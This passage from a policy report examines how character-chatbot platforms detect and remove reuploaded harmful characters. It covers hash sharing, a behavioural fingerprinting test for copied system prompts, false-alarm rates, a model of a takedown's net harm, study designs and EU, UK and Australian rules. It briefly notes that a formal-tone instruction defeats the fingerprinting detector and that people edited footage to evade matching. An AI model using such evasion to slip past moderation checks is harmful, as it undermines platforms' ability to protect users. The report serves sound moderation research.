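Some of the 300,000 copies got past the software because a core group kept editing the video to defeat it. Other people filmed their screens or recut the footage without trying to evade the software. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and began matching the soundtrack as well. A year later, Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified eight copies still on the site, including one sped-up version and others with added music. Eight is very few compared with 1.5 million, but outside researchers can count only the copies they think to search for.

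Characters are harder to match than the video was. A copied character can play the same killer with entirely new words and a new picture, while every copy of the video has to show the same event or nobody looking for it will want it.

Facebook also shared its hashes with other companies through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). By the end of 2024, the forum's database covered 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts, according to GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025). Seven more companies, including Anthropic and Roblox, joined the forum in 2025 (GIFCT, *Our Impact in 2025*, 2026). A similar database of removed characters would make it harder to move a killer character from one platform to another. It would be less useful for sexual characters, because JanitorAI allows many that Character.AI forbids, and it couldn't stop someone from running a removed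 character on a model at home.

### Asking both characters the same questions

The last method ignores the text and compares what the characters say. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, designed it for chatbot owners who suspect that someone has stolen their instructions. The researchers tested it on instructions they had written themselves and on reworded copies of them. The method has four steps:

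1. Ask the original chatbot 25 fixed questions, three times each, and average the embeddings of its answers to each question.
2. Put the same questions to the suspect, and to an unrelated chatbot that works in the same field.
3. For each question, calculate how close the suspect's answers are to the original's, and subtract how close the unrelated chatbot's answers are.
4. Call the suspect a copy if the result is above zero for more than half of the questions.

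The method had an average AUC of 0.88 when the original and the copy ran on the same model, and 0.73 when they ran on different models. Rewording the copy's instructions did little to hide it, because it still behaved the same way. But on a task with short answers, telling the copy to write in a formal academic tone cut the AUC from 0.98 to 0.55, which is close to guessing.

Chen and colleagues calculate that 25 questions would catch more than 99.9% of copies, since a copy gives a positive result on about 79% of questions, but this calculation leaves out false alarms. By their own reasoning, an unrelated chatbot's results average about zero, so a simple majority of them could be positive roughly half the time. Requiring 20 positive results out of 25 would flag only about 0.2% of unrelated chatbots, but it would catch just 55% of copies. Both figures assume that the questions are independent,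 which is not quite true.

A platform that stores the character definitions its users write has little need for this method. It would be more useful to an outsider, such as a grieving parent's lawyer who suspects that a character on another service is a copy but can't see its definition. The lower AUC would apply in that case, because the other service probably runs a different model. A second psychiatrist character might also resemble Dr. Holt more than the "unrelated" chatbot does, even if its creator didn't copy her.

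### Why most alarms could be false

Like the software that looks for returning authors, a program that looks for reuploads has to find a few cases among many innocent ones. Suppose there are 300,000 new characters a day, which fits the company's "hundreds of thousands", and, using invented numbers for the rest, that 300 of them are reuploads and the program catches 90% of those.

| | 1% false-alarm rate | 0.05% false-alarm rate |
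|---|---|---|
| Reuploads caught | 270 | 270 |
| Innocent characters flagged (out of 299,700) | 2,997 | 150 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8% | 64% |
| Innocent characters flagged in a year | 1.09 million | 55,000 |

At two minutes per alarm, reviewers would need 109 hours a day to check every alarm in the first column and 14 hours a day for the second. Rosen also warns that thousands of false alarms from video games could cause reviewers to miss a real attack.

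A false-alarm rate of 0.05% is hard to reach because the program compares each new character with every removed one. If a million removed characters are on file and each comparison has the same independent chance of a false match, only about one comparison in two billion can produce one.

The platform can make its alarms more reliable by using a looser matching threshold for authors who have recently had a takedown and flagging only near-exact matches from everyone else. Suppose authors with a recent takedown upload 3,000 of the day's new characters, and 150 of those are reuploads. Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, the program would catch 135 of the reuploads and wrongly flag only 28 or 29 other characters, so 83% of its alarms for this group would be right.

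### Characters that nobody copied

Methods that depend on copied text cannot detect a character that someone has re-created independently. If four strangers each write a character of the same dead teenager, their definitions may have only his name in common. The platform needs a rule about the subject, such as "no characters of real mass killers", and a way to apply it to characters it has never seen.

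A blocklist is the crudest way to recognise a removed character. A language model that reads the whole definition can do better, because it can recognise a killer from a description of the crime. Kieserman and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 in this way to label which characters came from existing books, films or games, and checked its labels against human ones for 149 characters. The classifier of unsafe characters could also be used, though it predicts whether a character will give bad answers, not whether its subject is forbidden.

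A rule that bans characters by subject also makes it less important to know whether a character is a reupload. If a platform forbids every character of Adam Lanza, it can remove a new one without finding out who wrote the text. This kind of rule works less well for private people such as Jennifer Crecente. A character's subject also doesn't determine its purpose, so a rule against Columbine characters could stop a teacher from making one of a survivor who talks about the attack.

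### Wrongful removals

No one has published a count of the characters that a platform has removed by mistake. The Reddit complaints that 404 Media described were about the app in general, and outsiders can't inspect a character once its page is gone.

The best evidence comes from Meta. In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone. Sixteen months later, Meta's software deleted the cartoon because it matched a picture that a human reviewer had wrongly added to a bank of forbidden images. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that the software had removed the cartoon from many other people's posts. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet Meta left the picture in the bank until the Board took up the case. The Board also learned that Meta did not measure how accurate its banks were for each rule.

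In this case the matching worked correctly but the original decision was wrong, so a lower false-alarm rate would not have helped. On a character platform, one mistaken takedown could likewise block every later copy of a harmless character, including any the author uploads to restore it.

Fan fiction is the most exposed to blocklists, because much of Character.AI's use grew out of it. A blocklist treats "Husband Snape", which Futurism describes as conversational fan fiction, the same as a character that recites the films' dialogue. Whether removing fan fiction is wrongful is partly a legal question. Character.AI leaves the choice to rights holders, but some parody and commentary may be lawful without their permission.

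There is a lack of well-documented mistakes involving historical figures, but they could easily happen. A blocklist that includes Adolf Hitler's name would block a history teacher's character as well as an admirer's. Just Security pointed out that the clean-up after the Christchurch attack raised the same problem, because matching software can delete news reports that show the banned footage.

*Original characters* can share a name with someone on the list. Few authors would innocently call a character Adam Lanza, but many people are called Molly Russell, and an author could easily give that name to a fictional character. Requiring a matching photograph as well as the name would spare most of those authors, but it would also let through an impersonation with a new picture.

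The Board recommended that Meta recheck banked images when users often win their appeals, set a time limit for removing images banked by mistake, and publish error rates for each rule. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it was testing a tool that uses patterns in appeals to find these mistakes. A character platform could do the same. Instead of deleting a suspected reupload, it could also make the character private until someone has checked it, so that a wrongly flagged author keeps the character and loses only a day or two of visitors.

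## Estimating and measuring the net effect of a takedown

Suppose moderators take seven days to find each copy of Dr. Maren Holt, and her author takes five days to post the next one. The platform then removes her about 30 times a year. If moderators find each copy in two days, the count rises to 52. If instead the author loses interest and waits 50 days between copies, it falls to six. Users see less of Dr. Holt in both cases, even though removals rise in the first and fall in the second.

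Counts also depend on what a platform includes. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025, according to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok*, but that total included comments for the first time. A character with one user also adds as much to a count as one with a million. Exposure is a better measure because most of the harm happens while people are talking to a character.

*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that platforms can remove many items without greatly reducing exposure to them. The study used an EU database in which platforms record each removal. YouTube recorded 408,400 removals of illegal content in 2024 and TikTok about 90,000, but the average item had been up for an estimated 286 days on YouTube and six on TikTok before removal.

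To see what such delays do, the researchers simulated posts spreading among 10,006 accounts linked in the same way as real Twitter accounts. At each step, the program deleted each illegal post with a fixed probability, which set how long posts lasted on average. Compared with no removals, people saw at least 95% less illegal content when posts lasted under nine hours on average, but only about 60% less when they lasted a day. Beyond 46 days, removal made no real difference to the amount of illegal content circulating, so YouTube's 408,400 removals may have achieved very little.

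Characters probably follow a different curve. A post gets most of its views within days, but people may use a character for months, so removing a character on day 46 can still prevent many conversations. The simulation also assumed that deleted posts never come back.

### A model of removal and return

Suppose a removed character always returns. In each cycle, a copy is up for u days and then down for d days, and while it is up it draws a share a of the original's audience. Its exposure on the platform, as a fraction of what it would have been with no takedown, is:

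x = a · u / (u + d)

The takedowns stop the remaining conversations, 1 − x. A share m of those moves elsewhere, to other characters or other services, where each conversation does h times as much harm as one with the original. If harm without any takedown is 1, then:

total harm = x + (1 − x) · m · h

This example uses the invented values u = 7, d = 5, a = 0.5, m = 0.4 and h = 1.5. If Dr. Holt had 10,000 conversations a month before the takedown, her copies would have 2,917 a month after it. Of the remaining 7,083 conversations, 2,833 would move elsewhere and do as much harm there as 4,250 conversations with the original. The total harm would equal that of 7,167 original conversations, a 28% reduction. The table changes one or two values at a time.

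| Situation | x | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| Moderators find each copy in 2 days | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| The author reposts immediately (d = 0) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Each copy regains the whole audience (a = 1) | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| The author reposts immediately and each copy regains the whole audience | 1 | 1 |
| 80% of the stopped conversations move (m = 0.8) | 0.29 | 1.14 |
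| 80% move, and moderators find each copy in 2 days | 0.14 | 1.17 |

Subtracting total harm from 1 gives the reduction:

reduction = (1 − x) · (1 − m · h)

The first bracket is positive whenever x is below 1, so takedowns reduce total harm exactly when m · h is below 1, however often the character returns. The same condition applied to a character that moves once to another service. Returns only make the benefit smaller. The whack-a-mole complaint is completely right only in the fifth row of the table, where each copy appears immediately and everybody finds it.

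A small benefit may not be worth the moderators' time. For example, if x is 0.95 and m · h is 0.6, their work reduces harm by 2%.

Takedowns can increase harm only if the conversations that move become more harmful, because m can't be more than 1. If 40% move, they have to become more than 2.5 times as harmful for the takedown to increase harm. When m · h is above 1, faster removal increases harm because it pushes more people towards the more dangerous alternative (see the last two rows).

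If users move to several places, m · h becomes a sum with one term for each place. Suppose 30% of the stopped conversations move to ordinary characters on the same platform, where each does 0.87 times as much harm as before, and 10% move to a service where each does twice as much. The sum is 0.26 + 0.20 = 0.46, which is below 1.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats regular users and newcomers alike, but people who never found the original have no reason to follow it elsewhere. If half of the stopped conversations would have been with such people, and they don't find anything similar, m can't be higher than 0.5. The model also assumes that the original's audience would have stayed the same size, so it underestimates how much the takedown of a fast-growing character prevents.

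Habituation could make takedowns less or more useful than the model predicts. Fans who repeatedly lose a character may learn where to look for the next copy, so *a* rises with each takedown. But if later conversations with a false therapist are more harmful than early ones, because the user has come to rely on it, then forcing the user to start again may reduce harm more than we would estimate by counting conversations. Starting again could also distress the user.

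The equation leaves out wrongful removals, although faster moderation may cause more of them. Truong and colleagues raise this objection to legal deadlines, since a platform that faces fines for being slow may delete lawful posts to be safe. France's Constitutional Council struck down a law with a 24-hour deadline partly because platforms would have had no time to wait for a judge. Truong and colleagues suggest making doubtful posts harder to find while moderators check them. The character platform Chai similarly hides from its public feed and default search any characters that its software flags as unsuitable for children, according to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety.

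The model also uses averages, but a single conversation can do enormous harm. If a killer character had 10,000 conversations a month before its removal, its copies would have about 1,430 a month even at x = 0.14, and one of those might help somebody plan an attack.

For a character that impersonates a dead child, the better measure is the share of time the page exists. At the starting values that share is 58%, and finding each copy in two days would cut it to 29%.

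### Which values have evidence behind them

The best evidence is for u, the time a copy stays up, though it comes from social media. Truong and colleagues estimate average delays of 31 days for Facebook, 87 for Instagram and 136 for Snapchat. The delay also varies widely by type of content. On TikTok it averaged one day for child endangerment and 54 for fraud, while on YouTube it averaged 2,362 days, or more than six years, for privacy violations. These estimates are probably too low, because the curve used to produce them gives little weight to very long delays and the database contains only items that a platform eventually found.

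The evidence on characters is only anecdotal. For example, one "pedophile" character was still up months after researchers reported it. Seven days is therefore an optimistic guess for a company that mostly waits for complaints.

The five-day value for d is based on banned Wikipedia editors who returned. An author who still has an account could repost within minutes, and many authors may never repost. The model's assumption that every character returns forever is the worst case for takedowns.

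The share of the audience that a copy regains, a, is a guess. Most copies of live chatbots have few conversations, though at least one has had millions. When moderation is slow, this share is the most important unknown. With YouTube's 286 days and the other starting values, total harm is 0.62 if copies regain 5% of the audience and 0.99 if they regain all of it.

The model also treats a and u as independent, though a copy's audience takes time to grow. If that audience grows steadily from zero to the original's full size over seven days, it averages half the original's size over the week, as in the starting values, but only a seventh over the first two days. Removing copies after two days would then cut x to 0.04 instead of 0.14, and total harm to 0.62 instead of 0.66.

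Nobody has measured m for characters either, and the nearest cases vary widely. One in seven banned image models reappeared on Hugging Face, while Parler's users seem to have replaced nearly all their visits with visits to similar sites. The only guide to h is the twofold gap in unsafe answers between the least safe character platform and the safest, and unsafe answers are a rough stand-in for harm.

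### Studies of return times

Without the platform's help, outsiders could measure how quickly characters return after being taken down. They would save the addresses and greetings of several thousand characters, check daily which had disappeared, and search for new characters with similar text. Some characters would disappear because their creators deleted them, so ideally the platform would confirm which ones it had removed.

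The researchers would also have to allow for characters that haven't returned when the study ends. Suppose a platform removes 100 characters and 20 return within a week. Of the other 80, the platform removed ten so recently that researchers can follow them for only that one week. In the second week, seven of the remaining 70 return. The estimated share still gone after two weeks is:

(80/100) × (63/70) = 0.72

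Looking only at the 27 that returned would make return seem certain and quick. The Wikipedia figure of five days has the same flaw because it leaves out everyone who stayed away.

Some lookalikes would have appeared even without the removals, so researchers should run the same search for lookalikes of similar characters that the platform left up. If 10% of those characters gain a lookalike within two weeks, compared with 28% of the removed ones, the removals probably account for the 18-point difference.

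### Studies of blocking and of users

A platform that is about to start blocking reuploads could introduce the blocking in stages. It would group its removed characters by subject, with all the Lanza characters in one group, and randomly choose the order in which the software began to recognise each group. For a few weeks, only some subjects would have blocking. The platform would then compare total conversations about each subject, including those with copies the software had missed.

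The platform should compare newly blocked subjects only with subjects still waiting to be blocked. Subjects blocked earlier are a bad benchmark because their conversation counts may still be falling. It would be wrong to leave known killer characters unblocked for the sake of an experiment, so the platform could block those at once and randomly choose when to block less serious cases, such as characters removed over copyright.

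The study would need only about 290 removed characters in each group to detect a fall from 30% to 20% in the share that return, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive and a 20% risk of missing the effect. Grouping characters by subject would raise that number. So would measuring conversations instead of returns, because a few popular characters account for most conversations.

A difference-in-differences analysis could estimate how a takedown affects users. The company would compare everyone who had talked to a character in the month before its removal with similar users of characters that stayed up. It would count the harmful replies each group received from any character on the platform, before and after the removal. If the monthly average per user fell from 20 to 12 in the first group and from 20 to 18 in the second, the takedown prevented about six harmful replies per user per month.

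Character.AI may already have the data for such a study. In December 2024 it removed three of one creator's five Adam Lanza characters and left the other two up. Users of the remaining two would make a good comparison group. Some users of the removed characters probably moved to those two, but unlike a newcomer to a forum, a new user doesn't change anyone else's chats.

The company's records don't show what people do after they leave. A panel like the one in the Parler study would, but 112,705 Americans are too few to study the removal of most characters. If 27,000 Americans had used a character, such a panel would include about nine of them. Such a panel could work only for mass removals like the Warner one.

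The withdrawal of a whole service from one country would be easier to study. The eSafety report records that Chub AI, which hosts downloadable characters, blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025. Researchers could compare how use of other character services changed after that date in Australia and in New Zealand. Some Australians may have kept using Chub AI by disguising their location. Before it withdrew, Chub AI had responded to some searches for restricted characters with the advice "Please use a VPN".

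A rough estimate of h would be the easiest to get. Researchers could post the same harmless-looking psychiatrist character privately on Character.AI and JanitorAI, ask both copies the same questions, and compare the shares of unsafe answers. This would also separate the effect of the platform's model from that of the character's text, which the test of 16 platforms couldn't do.

### What EU law requires platforms to publish

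Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms must record their removals in the public database that Truong and colleagues used. Each entry gives the dates when the user posted the item and when the platform acted, which is enough to estimate u. But the entries don't include views, so researchers can't use them to estimate exposure. They also don't show which items came from the same account or when the platform first learned of an item. Truong and colleagues want platforms to add all three, with account links that don't reveal who the user is.

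The date of discovery matters because the response times platforms publish start from the complaint. In their 2024 reports, the median response took less than 24 hours, so most of the long delays in the database must have come before anyone complained. A platform can respond to a complaint within a day even if the character has already been up for a year.

Article 23 of the DSA, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, requires platforms to warn people who frequently post "manifestly illegal content" and then suspend them for a reasonable time. Article 24 requires platforms to publish the number of these suspensions. But many harmful characters break a platform's rules without being manifestly illegal, so a ban on the author of a Lanza character might not be counted. The number also doesn't show how many suspended people came back.

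Companies used to present these reports in their own ways. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* introduced standard forms, and platforms had to start collecting data for them in July 2025. The largest platforms' first reporting period ended that December. According to the text in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, the first full period for other platforms is calendar year 2026, so their first full-year reports should appear in 2027. The DSA exempts small companies from most of these duties, and some services that receive displaced characters are small.

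Makers of general chatbots already report under the DSA. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers actions against accounts, and OpenAI explains in its report that penalties depend partly on whether the user is a repeat offender. Character.AI's terms, as ConductAtlas reproduces them, include a policy of closing the accounts of repeat copyright infringers "in appropriate circumstances". Outsiders can't tell from the terms how often the company applies this policy.

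### Britain's rules on user-made chatbots

After the reports about Sewell Setzer and the chatbot characters of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, Ofcom, the British communications regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, explained how the Act applies to chatbots in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). A service that lets users create chatbots and share them with other users is a "user-to-user service" under the Act. Anything those chatbots write counts as user-generated content, just as a person's post would. Character platforms must therefore assess the risk of illegal content, remove it quickly when they find it and give users an easy way to report it.

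Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that interacts only with its own user, can't search several websites and can't generate pornography. A public Dr. Holt on a character platform is covered, but the same false psychiatrist might not be on a companion app without character sharing. Ofcom said in that December 2025 explainer that it was supporting the government as it considered changing the law. Ofcom was still studying the subject in November 2026, when it published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions.

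The Act requires transparency reports only from services on a special register, as Ofcom's *Statement* (2025) confirms, so other platforms it covers don't have to publish anything about their removals. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* includes Facebook, Reddit and Roblox but no dedicated character platform, and it lists ChatGPT only for its search engine. To qualify, a user-to-user service needs at minimum more than 3 million monthly users in Britain and must let users send each other private messages. Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users worldwide, so more than a quarter of them would have to be in Britain to reach that number. The register may still grow, since Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026) noted in July that a few assessments were unfinished.

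Services on the register will publish their first reports in 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety*. Under a schedule to the Act, *Transparency reports by providers of Category 1 services* (2024), Ofcom can require them to report how many users they assume have encountered illegal content or content harmful to children. For characters, this measure of exposure would be far more useful than the number removed, but Ofcom can't demand such a report from a platform that isn't on the register.

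### What Australia obtained

The most detailed official figures on character platforms come from Australia. In October 2025, eSafety ordered Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, an app whose users can't share characters, to answer questions about the previous three months. Character.AI reported 3,164 confirmed user reports about pornography, 1,527 about child sexual exploitation and 642 about self-harm, a total of 5,333, or about 58 a day. Chai reported a total of 540 in the same categories. The difference could reflect the number of users, the rules or how easy reporting is, so it doesn't show which service is safer.

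Character.AI had 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. In the last section's example, a program with a 1% false-alarm rate created 109 hours of checking a day. That would take up about 85% of the moderators' time, even if all 16 worked eight-hour shifts every day of the week.

Two of the companies told eSafety that they measure something close to exposure. Chai says it tracks how often users have conversations on prohibited topics, and Character.AI says it tests how prevalent harmful material is. Comparing these measurements before and after a removal could show whether harmful conversations fell across the platform. eSafety's summary gives no results from either company and no count of characters removed or reuploaded. eSafety also didn't independently check the companies' answers.
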